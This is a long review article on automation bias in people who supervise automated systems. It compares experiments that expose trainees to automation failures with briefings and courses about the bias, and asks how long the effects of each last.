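# How long training against automation bias lasts in safety-critical supervision

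## Over-reliance on automation and two ways to train against it

People who supervise automated systems, such as airline pilots, nuclear plant operators and clinicians who use diagnostic software, tend to accept the system's output even when other available information contradicts it. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, call this automation bias. An organisation can respond by redesigning the system, changing the rules for its use or training the people who supervise it. They can practise on cases in which the automation fails, or take a course that teaches them about the bias. Such training may work at first but have little effect some months later.

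In an invented example of this pattern, an operator in a power-station control room is watching two cooling pumps, A and B. The monitoring software reports that a bearing in pump B is failing and recommends shutting B down. On the same panel, the temperature and vibration readings for B are normal, while those for A have been climbing for ten minutes. The operator has seen the software be right several hundred times, so she shuts down B without taking the few seconds needed to read the panel. The plant now depends on pump A, the one that is actually failing.

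### The errors and their opposite

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated output instead of checking other available information. The operator made a commission error by following an automated recommendation that was wrong. She would have made an omission error if she had overlooked pump A's rising temperature because the software raised no alarm. Both terms come from research on cockpits in the 1990s. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) applies them to AI systems almost unchanged.

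In *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026) count an error as automation bias only if contradicting evidence was available to the operator. A pilot who follows a wrong navigation instruction that no instrument contradicts has made a mistake, but on their view he shows no bias. They also exclude operators whose workload leaves them no reasonable chance to check. They separate weak automation bias, where the person never consults the contrary evidence, from strong automation bias, where the person knows of it and follows the machine anyway. A habit of looking at the gauges should help against the weak form, but it does little for someone who has already looked and still defers.

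Complacency, a related term, means checking an automated function less than its actual reliability warrants. It describes how a person monitors over time, and it need not lead to an error. An operator who has stopped looking at the pump readings is complacent even on days when the software is right. She is omitting verification, which means checking an automated output against independent information before acting on it.

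People can also rely on automation too little. In their 1997 analysis of how people use automation, Parasuraman and Riley called over-reliance "misuse" and the neglect of automation that would have done the job better "disuse". Training therefore aims for appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct outputs and rejecting wrong ones rather than trusting less across the board. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), a paper on AI models that audit software, describes the same idea as trust that matches the aid's actual reliability.

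### Students with and without an automated aid

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared what people noticed in a simulated flight task when some had an automated aid and others did not. Skitka's final report to NASA on the wider project, *Automation*, gives detailed figures for this comparison.

Eighty undergraduates each completed eight trials of a little over eight minutes at a desktop computer. They continuously used a joystick to keep a symbol aligned with a moving target. They also had to watch four gauges and a map, and press the right button whenever a gauge entered its red zone or their aircraft passed a waypoint. The eight trials contained 100 such events in total. Half of the students had an automated monitoring aid that announced events on the screen and recommended a response. The experimenters told these students that the aid could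 miss events and give faulty information, and that their other instruments were always accurate.

The aid failed on twelve of the 100 events. On six it gave no prompt, so only the gauges or the map showed that the students needed to act. The aided students missed an average of 2.44 of these six events (about 41%), while the unaided students missed 0.18 (3%). On the other six, the aid gave a directive that the instruments contradicted, and the aided students followed an average of 3.92 of these directives. One student followed none of them, and 23% of the group followed all six. The unaided students received no directives, so there is no comparison for this second type of error.

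Aided students still did better overall, responding correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events, compared with 83.68 for unaided students. Subtracting the scores shows that aided students gave about eleven more correct responses on the 88 events that the aid handled properly and about six fewer on the twelve that it got wrong. In the abstract of the 1999 paper, Skitka and colleagues write that the unaided participants "out-performed" the aided ones, which is true only for the events that the aid missed. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* reports a similar pattern in a medical task, where correct alerts reduced prescribing errors by 58.8% and incorrect alerts increased them by 86.6%.

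These totals show why a test of training has to include correct advice as well as wrong advice, preferably with correct advice in the majority, as at work. If a trainer had persuaded the aided students to ignore the aid altogether, they would have made no commission errors, but their total would have dropped by five events if they then performed like the unaided group. An experimenter who gives trainees only wrong advice cannot tell this outcome from an improvement.

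Results from students working for course credit after two five-minute practice runs are weak evidence about professionals, and few cockpit systems fail on 12% of events. But professionals do make the same errors. Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the alerting system falsely reported an engine fire. The experimenters had reminded the pilots beforehand of five other indicators of an engine fire. Virtually all the pilots shut down an engine, yet on a questionnaire afterwards they answered that the message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire. Their failure to apply a rule they knew casts doubt on any training that works by supplying knowledge.

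### An explanation in terms of attention

The students in the flight task underestimated the aid's accuracy, which counts against the simplest explanation for over-reliance, that people think the machine is better than it is. The aid gave notice of 94% of events, but its users put the figure at about 81% on average, and they underestimated the accuracy of its directives by a similar margin. People can underrate an aid and still leave the monitoring to it. According to Skitka, students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. The students filled in the questionnaire after the trials, so this belief may have resulted from how they had worked rather than caused it.

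Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, explained both complacency and automation bias in terms of attention. Their review of the experiments to that date found that complacency occurs when a person has several tasks at once and the manual ones compete with the automated one for attention. In the flight task, the joystick demanded constant attention, while the gauges, with an aid in place, seemed not to. Automation bias, in their view, depends on similar processes. The person relies on the prompt instead of checking the raw readings, or looks at the readings without noticing that they contradict the prompt. Trust also matters in their account, because a person who trusts an aid has less reason to attend to it.

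Competition between tasks cannot fully explain automation bias. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found the bias in people with a single task, such as interpreting an electrocardiogram with computer support. If attention is the cause there too, something other than a second task must be drawing it away from the evidence. That could be the wish to save effort, the explanation Skitka and colleagues favoured.

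Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their review that complacency and automation bias affect both novices and experts. They wrote that simple practice does not overcome complacency and that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The attention account makes this plausible. If a person stops checking an aid because other work takes up her attention, telling her that the aid can be wrong does not reduce her workload or let her look at more things.

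The claim is nonetheless broader than the evidence available in 2010 could establish, and is best read as a hypothesis for later experiments. Training that fails to prevent an error may still make it rarer, and in one experiment in Skitka's own report, participants had already made fewer commission errors after a briefing about the bias. "Simple practice" is also ambiguous, because practice with an aid that works may teach people that checking is a waste of time, while practice with one that fails could teach them that it is worthwhile. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues later studied the first failure people meet after a run of correct operation, and compared the effects of wrong advice and missing advice.

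### Practising on failures and learning about the bias

Scenario-based training consists of practice on realistic cases, some with wrong or missing automated outputs, followed by feedback. The operator in the invented example might work through twenty cases in a simulator. The monitoring software reports eighteen correctly, names the wrong pump in one, and misses a deteriorating pump in the other. She doesn't know in advance which two cases contain the errors. Afterwards, an instructor reviews the recording with her and shows which readings contradicted the software and when she could have seen them. Failure exposure is the part of the session in which she experiences an automation failure, and experimenters have studied it separately from the surrounding practice.

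This kind of training tries to change what people expect and what they do by habit. Someone who has shut down the wrong pump in a simulator should find it easier to imagine that a report is wrong, and someone who has compared reports with readings twenty times may keep doing so out of habit. The risk is that trainees come to expect too many errors. Jovchevski and colleagues mention research on algorithm aversion, in which people who had seen an algorithm err later discounted its advice even though it outperformed human judgment. A trainee may also learn little beyond the particular fault, so that she later distrusts reports about that pump but accepts the rest as before.

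A conceptual course teaches about automation bias and the limits of a system through lectures, text or video, without practice on failures. Operators would learn what commission and omission errors are, hear about accidents these errors contributed to, and read about the conditions in which the monitoring software tends to go wrong. The hope is that operators who understand the tendency will watch for it in themselves. When Aviation Today asked Skitka for remedies, she suggested that the most immediate step was to point out potential errors during training. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue for qualification standards, reasoning that users' misunderstanding of what a system can do contributes to harm. A course is also cheap compared with a simulator session, and an employer can give it to everyone at once.

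However, some people have relied too much on automation despite already having this knowledge. The pilots with the false fire message could say what a sound diagnosis required. The experimenters told the aided students that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges were always right, but the students still followed about two-thirds of the aid's wrong directives. A course therefore has to achieve something that a plain warning did not, perhaps by describing the errors and telling people how to catch them. Many real programmes combine a lecture with simulator practice, and a study of such a programme cannot show which component was effective unless some trainees receive only one of them.

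### Why an effect may fade, and whether it carries over

On the day of training, the failure is fresh in trainees' minds, and they can guess that the test will contain more. Back in the control room, they may see only correct reports for months. Every check then confirms what the software reported, so they can easily stop checking when they are under time pressure.

Retention is the part of a training effect that remains at a later test, and the retention interval is the time between the end of training and that test. Suppose a group of operators follows four of six wrong recommendations before training, two just after it, and three when tested three months later. Half of the effect remains after a retention interval of three months. Refresher training, which is further training after an interval, would aim to restore the other half.

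General research on skill retention gives some reason to expect the effects of training to fade. Arthur, Bennett and colleagues (1998), in *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention*, combined 189 data points from 53 articles and found almost no loss immediately after training, but a loss of about 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. Cognitive tasks showed greater losses than physical ones. *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025) covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports and criticises earlier reviews for relying on a modest number of studies, most of them with short retention intervals. However, it concerns procedural skills with a motor component, whereas verification depends mostly on where operators look and whether they bother to check. Both reviews also deal with skills that people had stopped using, while an operator has occasion to check a report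 on every shift. Those regular opportunities might maintain the habit of checking, or they might weaken it because checks so seldom find anything. General findings on skill decay cannot settle which is more likely.

Transfer occurs when training affects performance on a task, system or setting that the training did not cover. For example, the operator trained on the pump software would show transfer if she also began to check the output of a new alarm system she had never practised with. Retention does not guarantee transfer, since she might remember the lesson about the pumps for years without applying it elsewhere. Transfer to AI systems that answer in prose could be especially difficult. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, raises the concern that fluent, assured language conveys more confidence than the content warrants and so makes automation bias more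 likely. This is plausible, but none of the studies in the review tested it directly. Such a system may also have no equivalent of a second set of gauges, so a person who has learned to compare a report with the readings beside it would first have to find something to compare it with.

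## Experiments that expose trainees to automation failures

The students in the flight task of Skitka and colleagues had heard that their aid could be wrong, but they followed most of its wrong directives. In experiments published between 2006 and 2012, psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology gave a similar warning to every participant with an automated aid, let some of them also experience a failure, and then observed who caught a later failure. Since all of these participants had heard the warning, the experimenters could attribute a difference between the groups to the experience of failure.

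### AutoCAMS and the verification score

The participants worked with AutoCAMS, a computer simulation of a spacecraft's life-support system. Five subsystems keep oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and other cabin conditions within a target range, usually without help. Occasionally a valve leaks or sticks, or a sensor fails, and the participant has to find the cause and repair it with support from an automated aid. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, by Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, describes what happens after a fault.

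A master alarm comes on, and the aid displays a diagnosis, such as a blocked valve, and a list of recommended actions. The participant clicks an icon to acknowledge the alarm. Before acting on the aid's advice, she can compare the diagnosis with independent readings: tank levels, gas flow in different parts of the system, and a graph of the past four minutes. She then sends a repair order from a maintenance menu and controls the affected subsystem by hand for the 60 seconds that the repair takes. If the order matches the real fault, the subsystem returns to normal. Otherwise, she has to keep controlling it by hand while she looks for the true cause.

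Each reading stays hidden until the participant clicks on it, and it disappears after ten seconds. Checking therefore takes a little effort, and the computer logs every click. Two other duties compete for the participant's attention. She has to record a reading every minute and click on a connection icon as soon as it appears, which happens at unpredictable moments.

From the log, the researchers calculate a verification score. For each fault they work out beforehand which readings a person would have to consult to confirm or reject the aid's diagnosis. They then count how many of these the participant opened before sending the repair order:

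verification score = relevant readings checked ÷ relevant readings available

A participant who opens three of four relevant readings scores 0.75. A score of 0 means she accepted the diagnosis without opening any relevant readings, and a score of 1 means she opened all of them. In later experiments, the Berlin researchers also used a shorter list of only the readings needed to tell whether the diagnosis was right, which for most faults was two to four. People score much higher on the short list, so the two kinds of score are not comparable.

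Missed alarms need a different measure because the aid gives no diagnosis to check. The researchers counted how many readings each participant opened per minute in the two minutes before a fault, while the aid indicated that nothing was wrong.

In groups of about a dozen students, a difference in checking is far easier to detect than a difference in errors. Each participant produces a verification score at every fault, but an experimenter can surprise her with a false diagnosis only once or twice before she starts to expect another. Each person therefore often provides only a single yes-or-no result for commission errors.

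### Training with false diagnoses

Manzey, Bahner and Hüper first tested failure exposure with false diagnoses, in a study of 24 people that they presented in 2006 and published in full in 2008. Some participants received false diagnoses from the aid during training, while a control group was told only that the aid might fail. In the test that followed, participants who had received false diagnoses checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. However, Bahner and colleagues note that when the aid displayed no fault, these participants looked at the readings no more often than the control group did. They still relied on the aid to alert them to faults.

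Better checking does not necessarily mean fewer errors. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012), 21% of participants, about five of 24, followed the aid when it gave a false diagnosis in the test. These people had tended to accept diagnoses without proper checks throughout. Five errors across two groups are too few to show whether the training reduced errors, so the experiment is good evidence only for an effect on checking.

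### Training with missed alarms

Bahner and colleagues then ran the reverse experiment, in which the aid missed faults during training but correctly diagnosed every one it reported. Twenty-three engineering students supplied usable data. They spent a four-hour session learning to find and repair faults by hand, then returned on another day to learn to use the aid and take the test.

The training with the aid lasted an hour and contained ten faults. All the students received an explicit warning that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check the system. The aid failed to report two of the ten faults for the exposed group and reported all ten for the warning-only group. The students recorded every fault they noticed, and the experimenter gave them feedback on this record after each 20-minute unit so that no missed fault went unnoticed.

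The test was on the same day, so it measured an immediate effect, not retention. It lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid handled the first nine correctly, missed the tenth, handled the next two correctly, missed the thirteenth and gave a false diagnosis for the fourteenth.

Before the first nine faults, while the aid indicated that all was well, the exposed students opened about 19 readings a minute and the warning-only students about 14. This extra monitoring helped at the tenth fault, when the aid gave no alarm. In the warning-only group, 80% made an omission error, meaning the system reached a critical state before they reacted, compared with 18.2% of the exposed group. These percentages fit eight of ten students and two of eleven. The groups are tiny, but a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance.

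At the thirteenth fault, the gap had almost disappeared. An omission error was made by 22.2% of the warning-only group and, again, 18.2% of the exposed group. The warning-only students had received no further instruction, but they had experienced one missed alarm in the middle of the test. It seems to have helped them about as much as two misses with feedback had helped the exposed group.

Because of this retraining effect, only the first failure in a test shows how people who have already experienced a failure differ from people who have not. The problem is worse in studies of retention. Suppose a researcher tests everyone right after training and again three months later. The first test exposes the control group to failures too, so if the two groups perform alike at three months, the researcher cannot conclude that the training has worn off. She could avoid this by testing different people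 on the two dates, or by leaving failures out of the first test and measuring only how much people check the automation.

Catching a real automation failure at work presumably has a similar effect to experiencing one in a simulator. But if the aid is very reliable, an operator may wait years for a failure, and she may learn the lesson from an accident.

Training on missed alarms did not make the students more careful about diagnoses. Over the first nine faults, they opened about 60% of the relevant readings before accepting a diagnosis, and 74% of them followed the false diagnosis at the end. Neither figure differed between the groups. The students who caught the false diagnosis had checked thoroughly from the start, with an average verification score of 0.89 over the first nine faults, compared with 0.49 for those who followed it.

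The equal error rates are weaker evidence of this than they appear. By the fourteenth fault, the warning-only students had experienced two missed alarms in the test, so both groups had experienced the same kind of failure. The verification scores from the first nine faults are better evidence, because at that stage only the exposed group had experienced any failure. They also agree with the earlier experiment, in which false diagnoses in training improved the checking of diagnoses but not the monitoring between alarms, while missed alarms improved the monitoring but not the checking.

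Bahner and colleagues conclude that training should include a failure of every function that the aid performs. They also see an advantage in such narrow learning, because a person who loses confidence only in the function that failed can go on using the others, as appropriate reliance requires. An older study by Muir and Moray found that distrust spread from one function of a system to another, so people do not always learn this narrowly. When they do, trainees remain unprepared for any kind of failure that the trainer did not anticipate.

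### Checking the readings without taking them in

In the missed-alarm experiment, about a fifth of the students who accepted the false diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to reject it. Manzey and colleagues examined this behavior in two further experiments with an updated version of AutoCAMS.

In the first experiment, 14 engineering students worked without an aid and 42 had one of three aids. The simplest gave only a diagnosis, another added recommended actions, and the most automated carried out the actions itself once the student had confirmed the diagnosis. The experimenters told the 42 students that their aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. None of the aids failed during practice. The students then received 18 correct diagnoses over about two hours, followed by a false one.

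While the aids worked, students who had one diagnosed nearly all the faults correctly, compared with about 91% for those without one. They also appeared to check well, opening an average of 93.5% of the necessary readings, with no decline over the two hours. Over time they made less use of readings that were relevant but not strictly necessary, which Manzey and colleagues interpret as learning to check efficiently. Checking was less complete for harder faults, at 97.6% of the necessary steps for the simplest diagnoses and 91.1% for the most complex.

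Even so, 18 of the 42 students followed the false diagnosis, with no significant difference between the three aids. The fault was not especially difficult to diagnose, since 13 of the 14 students without an aid identified it correctly.

Seven of the 18 had skipped some of the necessary readings. The other 11 had opened all of them, so the evidence against the diagnosis had been on their screens before they ordered the wrong repair. Students who caught the false diagnosis slowed down when the readings did not fit it, while those who followed it kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues call this a "looking-but-not-seeing" effect and compare it to inattentional blindness, in which people fail to notice something in plain view because their attention is elsewhere.

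These students fit neither of the two forms of automation bias that Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish. They consulted the contrary evidence, which rules out the weak form. The strong form requires realising that the evidence is contrary, and they apparently never did.

Trainees who have been drilled in opening the right gauges might do so out of routine, without the readings affecting their decisions. A trainer who checks the log or the verification score could easily miss this, because a click shows only that a reading was on the screen. Asking trainees what the reading was and whether it fitted the diagnosis would be a better test.

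### One early failure and up to two hours of correct advice

Manzey and colleagues asked such questions in their second experiment. They also varied how much correct advice people received after a failure, which makes this experiment the most informative of the Berlin series on how long the effect lasts. The 88 participants were engineering students in four groups of 22, and all used the most automated aid.

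*Misuse of automation*, a 2010 conference paper by Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, had already reported the same experiment. The participants, groups and error counts are identical, so the two publications are one piece of evidence. The conference paper gives more detail on the preparation. On the first day, the students spent about four hours learning to diagnose and manage seven faults by hand. On the second day, they took a 45-minute test, and only those who passed went on to the experiment. On the third day, they had a short practice trial with the aid, which gave only correct diagnoses, and heard the usual warning to check it.

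Two of the four groups then received a false diagnosis at the start of the session. All four groups next received a run of correct diagnoses, either five in half an hour or twenty in two hours, followed by a final false one. All the students expected a session of five half-hour blocks, so none could tell that the end was near. The simulation stopped as soon as a student accepted or rejected the final diagnosis, and the student then had to report which readings she had opened and what they had shown.

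In this experiment, students were exposed to failure through a single false diagnosis, and no instructor reviewed it with them afterwards. This is much less than a full programme of scenario-based training would provide, although a student who accepted the first false diagnosis would have discovered the error when the repair failed.

Of the 44 students with no earlier exposure, nine followed the final false diagnosis (20.4%). Of the 44 who had met an earlier failure, two did (4.5%). This is a large reduction in a bias that, according to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, training cannot prevent. But the result looks different when the short and long sessions are separated:

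| Correct diagnoses before the final false one | Errors without earlier exposure | Errors with earlier exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Five, in half an hour | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| Twenty, in two hours | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Both sessions together | 9 of 44 | 2 of 44 |

None of the exposed students made the error in the short session, and the two groups differed by one student in the long session. If exposure made no difference, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one in the short session would be about 0.02 by Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small counts. For the long session the probability is 1, so those counts contain no evidence of protection. The effect in the combined figure comes almost entirely from the students who worked for half an hour, so it is little evidence that protection lasted through two hours of correct advice.

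The table does not prove that the protection wore off, either. Errors among exposed students rose from none to two out of 22, which could easily be chance. The gap also narrowed because students without exposure made fewer errors in the long session than in the short one, three compared with six. Manzey and colleagues had expected the opposite, on the theory that a longer run of correct advice would make people more complacent, but they found no significant effect of its length on errors. There were too few errors in total to tell whether the protection lasted or faded quickly.

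The data on checking are more consistent. Manzey and colleagues found that, over the twenty correct diagnoses in the long session, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for students who had not. This difference did not change significantly between the first half hour and the last. The exposed students also did not take significantly longer to confirm or reject a diagnosis, so the extra checking seems to have added little time.

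The exposed students' trust in the aid changed more. They rated their trust on a ten-point scale before each block and at the end. Their ratings fell steeply after the early failure and then rose slowly as the aid gave correct diagnoses, but stayed below the other group's until that group experienced its own failure. Manzey and colleagues estimate that it took about twenty correct diagnoses to make up for one false one. Because trust recovered while checking stayed high, they conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much they say they trust the aid. If so, an employer who wants to know whether training is still working should observe how operators check rather than rely on asking them about trust.

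This is still a weak test of durability. Checking did not decline significantly among the students without exposure either, so the session never produced the gradual loss of vigilance that training is supposed to resist. The exposed students' checking was also so close to 100% that a small change would have been hard to detect. Manzey and colleagues write that the persistent checking reduced the probability of a commission error, but a difference of two errors against three in the long session does not establish this.

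The students' reports of what they had seen help explain why more checking does not necessarily reduce errors. Of the 11 students who followed the final false diagnosis, six had not opened every necessary reading. The other five had opened them all, but four of them could not correctly report what the readings had shown. Three of these four said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid's diagnosis were right, but it had been much lower. Only one of the 11 knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, and he could give no clear reason. Among the 77 students who rejected the diagnosis, only four could not recall all the necessary readings they had checked.

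Students might also have failed to report a reading because they forgot it, but the experimenters asked immediately, and most students who had rejected the diagnosis remembered well. Inattentive checking is therefore the more likely explanation. It is unclear whether failure exposure reduces inattentive checking, because Manzey and colleagues do not say which of these causes led to the two errors in the exposed groups.

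Error rates also varied considerably between experiments that used nearly the same task. Among students with the most automated aid and no earlier exposure, 35.7% followed the first false diagnosis in the 2012 article's first experiment and 20.4% in its second. Selection may partly explain the difference, because the second experiment admitted only students who had passed a practical skills test. The effect of training therefore has to be measured by comparing groups within one experiment. Comparing the 4.5% of exposed students in one study with the 74% in the missed-alarm study would greatly overstate it.

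Manzey and colleagues acknowledge that over-reliance at work develops over months and years, whereas experimenters have to reproduce it within hours. Even the students in the long session had experienced the failure earlier the same day with the same aid, and the final failure was again a false diagnosis. Operators returning to the control room after a course have none of these advantages.

### A test one week after training

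In a later experiment on a simulated process-control task, forty-five people trained for three and a half hours with automation that could detect, diagnose and repair faults. The automation worked perfectly throughout for one group, misdiagnosed faults for another, and failed to detect them for a third. A week later, everyone took a three-hour test with automation that produced both kinds of failure.

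Training with faults that the automation missed left people very prone to automation bias when it gave a wrong diagnosis. Wrong diagnoses also led to far more errors than missed faults did.

This agrees with the Berlin finding that training on missed alarms does not protect people against false diagnoses. It also suggests that such training can do harm, although the Berlin students who trained on missed alarms were no worse at checking diagnoses than the warning-only group. The harm may arise because trainees see the aid miss some faults but correctly diagnose every fault it reports, and reasonably infer that they can trust its diagnoses. Training with only one kind of failure would then make people more cautious about that failure but too confident about others.

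The experiment also suggests that some effect of exposure to failures can last at least a week, but it does not show that the useful part lasts that long. In summarising their results, the experimenters claim no advantage for people who had trained with wrong diagnoses over those who had trained with perfect automation. They tested people only after the week had passed, so a weak effect could mean either that the benefit had faded or that the training had never worked well.

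The differences in trust that the training had created disappeared during the test session. This may be another case of participants learning from the test itself, since by the end all of them had experienced both kinds of failure. Measuring how much of the protection lasts a week would require testing some people on the day of training and others a week later, then comparing their errors at the first failure. The groups would also have to be considerably larger than those in the Berlin experiments, which had at most 22 students each.

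## Experiments that tell people about the bias

All the Berlin students with an aid were told that it could fail and that they should check it, so those experiments cannot show whether telling them this helped. Skitka tested this in the second study of her report to NASA. She used the flight task in which aided students had followed about two-thirds of the wrong directives, and varied the briefing between crews. She also examined whether a second person would catch errors that someone working alone would miss.

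### Three briefings for one task

The 144 students formed 48 crews of two and 48 crews of one. In the two-person crews, the pilot worked the joystick and pressed all the buttons. The co-pilot helped watch the gauges and the map, and worked through 75 two-digit multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. Every crew had the automated aid and heard, as in the earlier study, that it could be wrong.

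The rest of the briefing varied. The experimenters told some crews only that they could verify the aid's directives against the instruments, the wording used in Skitka's earlier studies. They told others that they must verify every directive. The last group received this second instruction and a very short conceptual course. The course taught the students that people tend to rely too much on automated aids, explained omission and commission errors, and described how to prevent them by watching the instruments even when the aid gives no prompt and by verifying what it recommends. In each group, half of the crews saw the word "Verify" on the screen with each directive.

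After five minutes of practice, the crews completed four trials in which the aid missed six events and gave six wrong directives. Crews who could verify followed an average of 3.84 of the six wrong directives, compared with 3.31 for crews who had to verify and 2.59 for crews who took the short course. The second crew member and the on-screen prompt had no effect on commission errors. Omission errors averaged 1.85 out of six, and none of the experimental conditions affected them. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, reports the same pattern.

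The course reduced commission errors by about a third compared with the weakest briefing. Crews who took it still followed more than two out of six wrong directives, in the same session where they learned what a commission error was.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement came from learning about the bias. The course included the order to verify, so the effect of the teaching itself is the difference between crews who were only ordered to verify (3.31) and crews who took the course (2.59). Skitka reports that this difference was statistically significant, but her figures do not support that. Assuming 32 crews in each group, the means and standard deviations give a probability of about 0.14 that chance alone would produce a gap this large. The probability is about 0.004 for the gap between crews who were told that they could verify (3.84) and those who took the course. The course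 therefore probably worked better than telling crews that they could verify, but the evidence that it worked better than ordering them to verify is weak.

The lack of any effect on omission errors makes sense if attention is the problem. A wrong directive at least draws the crew's attention to a particular gauge when they need to check it. When the aid misses an event, nothing on the screen prompts a check, so the crew has to be watching the gauges already. Students who know about omission errors still have to divide their attention between the gauges and a joystick.

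The co-pilots had no joystick to operate, but their multiplication problems may have kept them from helping. People also often make less effort when they share a task. Skitka cites an earlier experiment in which people in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as people working alone when they had to spot brief flashes on a screen.

### The same remedies with professional pilots

Researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center ran a companion study with professional pilots, all in two-person crews. The pilots' automation bias persisted despite changes to the display and explicit training to verify the automation's output. A short summary of both studies reports fewer errors from training about the bias only among the students. The best predictors of the pilots' performance were how well they had done on a control leg of the flight and how important the event was.

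The study of professional pilots also found that a second crew member does not remove the bias, but it did not replicate the benefit of the course. (The summary reports that omission errors fell among the students, but Skitka's full report and the journal article both give commission errors, so the summary is probably wrong.) Professional pilots already know to cross-check their instruments, so a briefing may add less for them than for students new to the task. The study may also have had too few crews to detect a modest benefit.

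The pilots' memories suggest another reason an order to verify may fail. In earlier simulations with single pilots, some who had responded to a false engine-fire message later remembered other signs of fire that had never appeared. The researchers called this "phantom memory" and found it again in the two-person crews. It resembles the error of the AutoCAMS students who opened a reading that contradicted the aid and then reported the value that would have confirmed it. Reminding a pilot with such a memory to verify would not help, because he believes he already did.

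### Warnings about a medical AI

Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, tested much shorter messages. Participants imagined they were clinicians screening tissue samples for an invented disease. Each sample was a picture of dark and light cells, and the more common colour determined whether the patient had the disease. A simulated AI displayed its recommendation above the picture. It was right about 50 of the 60 samples and wrong about the other ten, which all had the same 60-to-40 mix of colours. Participants then classified 25 more samples without the AI, so the researchers could see whether they had picked up its error and would repeat it.

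The first experiment split 175 university students into three groups. One read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, another read that 80% were correct, and the last read nothing about its accuracy. In the second experiment, about half of the 198 online participants read a general warning that AI systems "are not infallible" and can make biased or wrong recommendations. The third experiment repeated this comparison with 243 people and added a group who read the warning but worked without AI advice throughout. The messages appeared once, before the task began.

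| Experiment and message | Errors on samples the AI got wrong | Errors on the same mix after the AI went off |
|---|---|---|
| 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| 1: no figure | 29% | 19% |
| 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| 3: warning, but no AI advice | 4% | 6% |

(The figures for the second experiment are averages of two subgroups, one with an AI that missed the disease and one with an AI that raised false alarms. This difference had no significant effect.)

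In the first experiment, students who read "20% wrong" made fewer errors than those who read no figure, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the AI's advice. Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The results are in that direction, but the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly.

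Knowing how often a system errs does not by itself make someone examine each recommendation. The students who read no figure estimated the AI's error rate most accurately, at 22% on average against a true 17%, but they also followed more wrong advice than the other two groups. The students in Skitka's flight task had similarly underrated their aid while relying on it.

In *The Effect of Informing Participants of the Response Bias*, people searched for mines with an automated target recognition system. When the system raised many false alarms, people who did not know its false-alarm rate became more willing to report a mine themselves, even though mines were no more common. People who knew the rate were about equally willing to report one whether false alarms were frequent or rare.

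The general warning worked well in Vicente and Matute's second experiment, but in the third it made little difference while the AI was giving advice. Warned participants got 32% of the critical samples wrong and unwarned participants 35%, compared with 4% for those without advice. After the AI was switched off, the warned group no longer differed significantly from the group that had never had advice, while the unwarned group still did. Vicente and Matute take this as evidence that the warning kept people from adopting the AI's error, but testing the warning requires comparing the warned and unwarned groups, and they did not differ significantly at this stage. The warning may have helped in the third experiment, but the evidence for it comes mainly from the second.

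The warning at least did not lead people to ignore good advice. In the third experiment, the AI was right about the samples with the opposite mix of colours. People without advice got 13% of these wrong, warned participants 5% and unwarned participants 3%, so the warned group kept most of the benefit of the advice. Appropriate reliance requires this, but the task made it easy because anyone who doubted the AI could look at the picture and usually find the right answer within seconds. That is seldom possible in a real diagnosis.

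Other experimenters have had less success with such messages. Vicente and Matute cite earlier studies in which telling people about errors did not necessarily make them follow wrong advice less. One of these is *Check the box! How to deal with automation bias*, which concerns AI in personnel selection. Vicente and Matute suggest that differences in tasks and procedures could explain the conflicting results, but cannot say which differences matter.

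### Reminders on the screen and lessons in memory

A warning and a conceptual course can contain the same sentences but fail for different reasons. An operator who took a course in March may fail to recall it in September, when she is busy and the software's report looks as convincing as usual. A warning beside each report does not require her to remember anything, but she may stop reading it after seeing it beside several hundred correct reports.

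The word "Verify" in the crew experiment was a warning of this second kind, and it had no effect even within a single session. It appeared with both correct and incorrect directives, so it gave the crews no reason to check some more carefully than others. A prompt that appeared only when the instrument readings conflicted with the aid's directive might work better, but a system that could detect the conflict could simply report it.

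Vicente and Matute's message falls between a prompt and a course. People read it once and then had to keep it in mind, but the whole task took only about a quarter of an hour. Skitka's crews also went straight from their briefing to the test. None of these experiments measured retention or tested teaching as extensive as the AI literacy courses that some physicians take. Those courses last for hours, and people might retain more from them than from a few sentences from an experimenter.

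An employer could both teach the course and leave a reminder on the screen. If the operators did well six months later, nobody could tell whether they had remembered the course or read the reminder. A researcher measuring retention therefore has to remove the reminder for the test.

### A rule or an expectation

Instruction teaches people a rule, such as comparing every directive with the gauges. Seeing the aid fail changes what they expect from it, so they check the gauges because a directive might be wrong.

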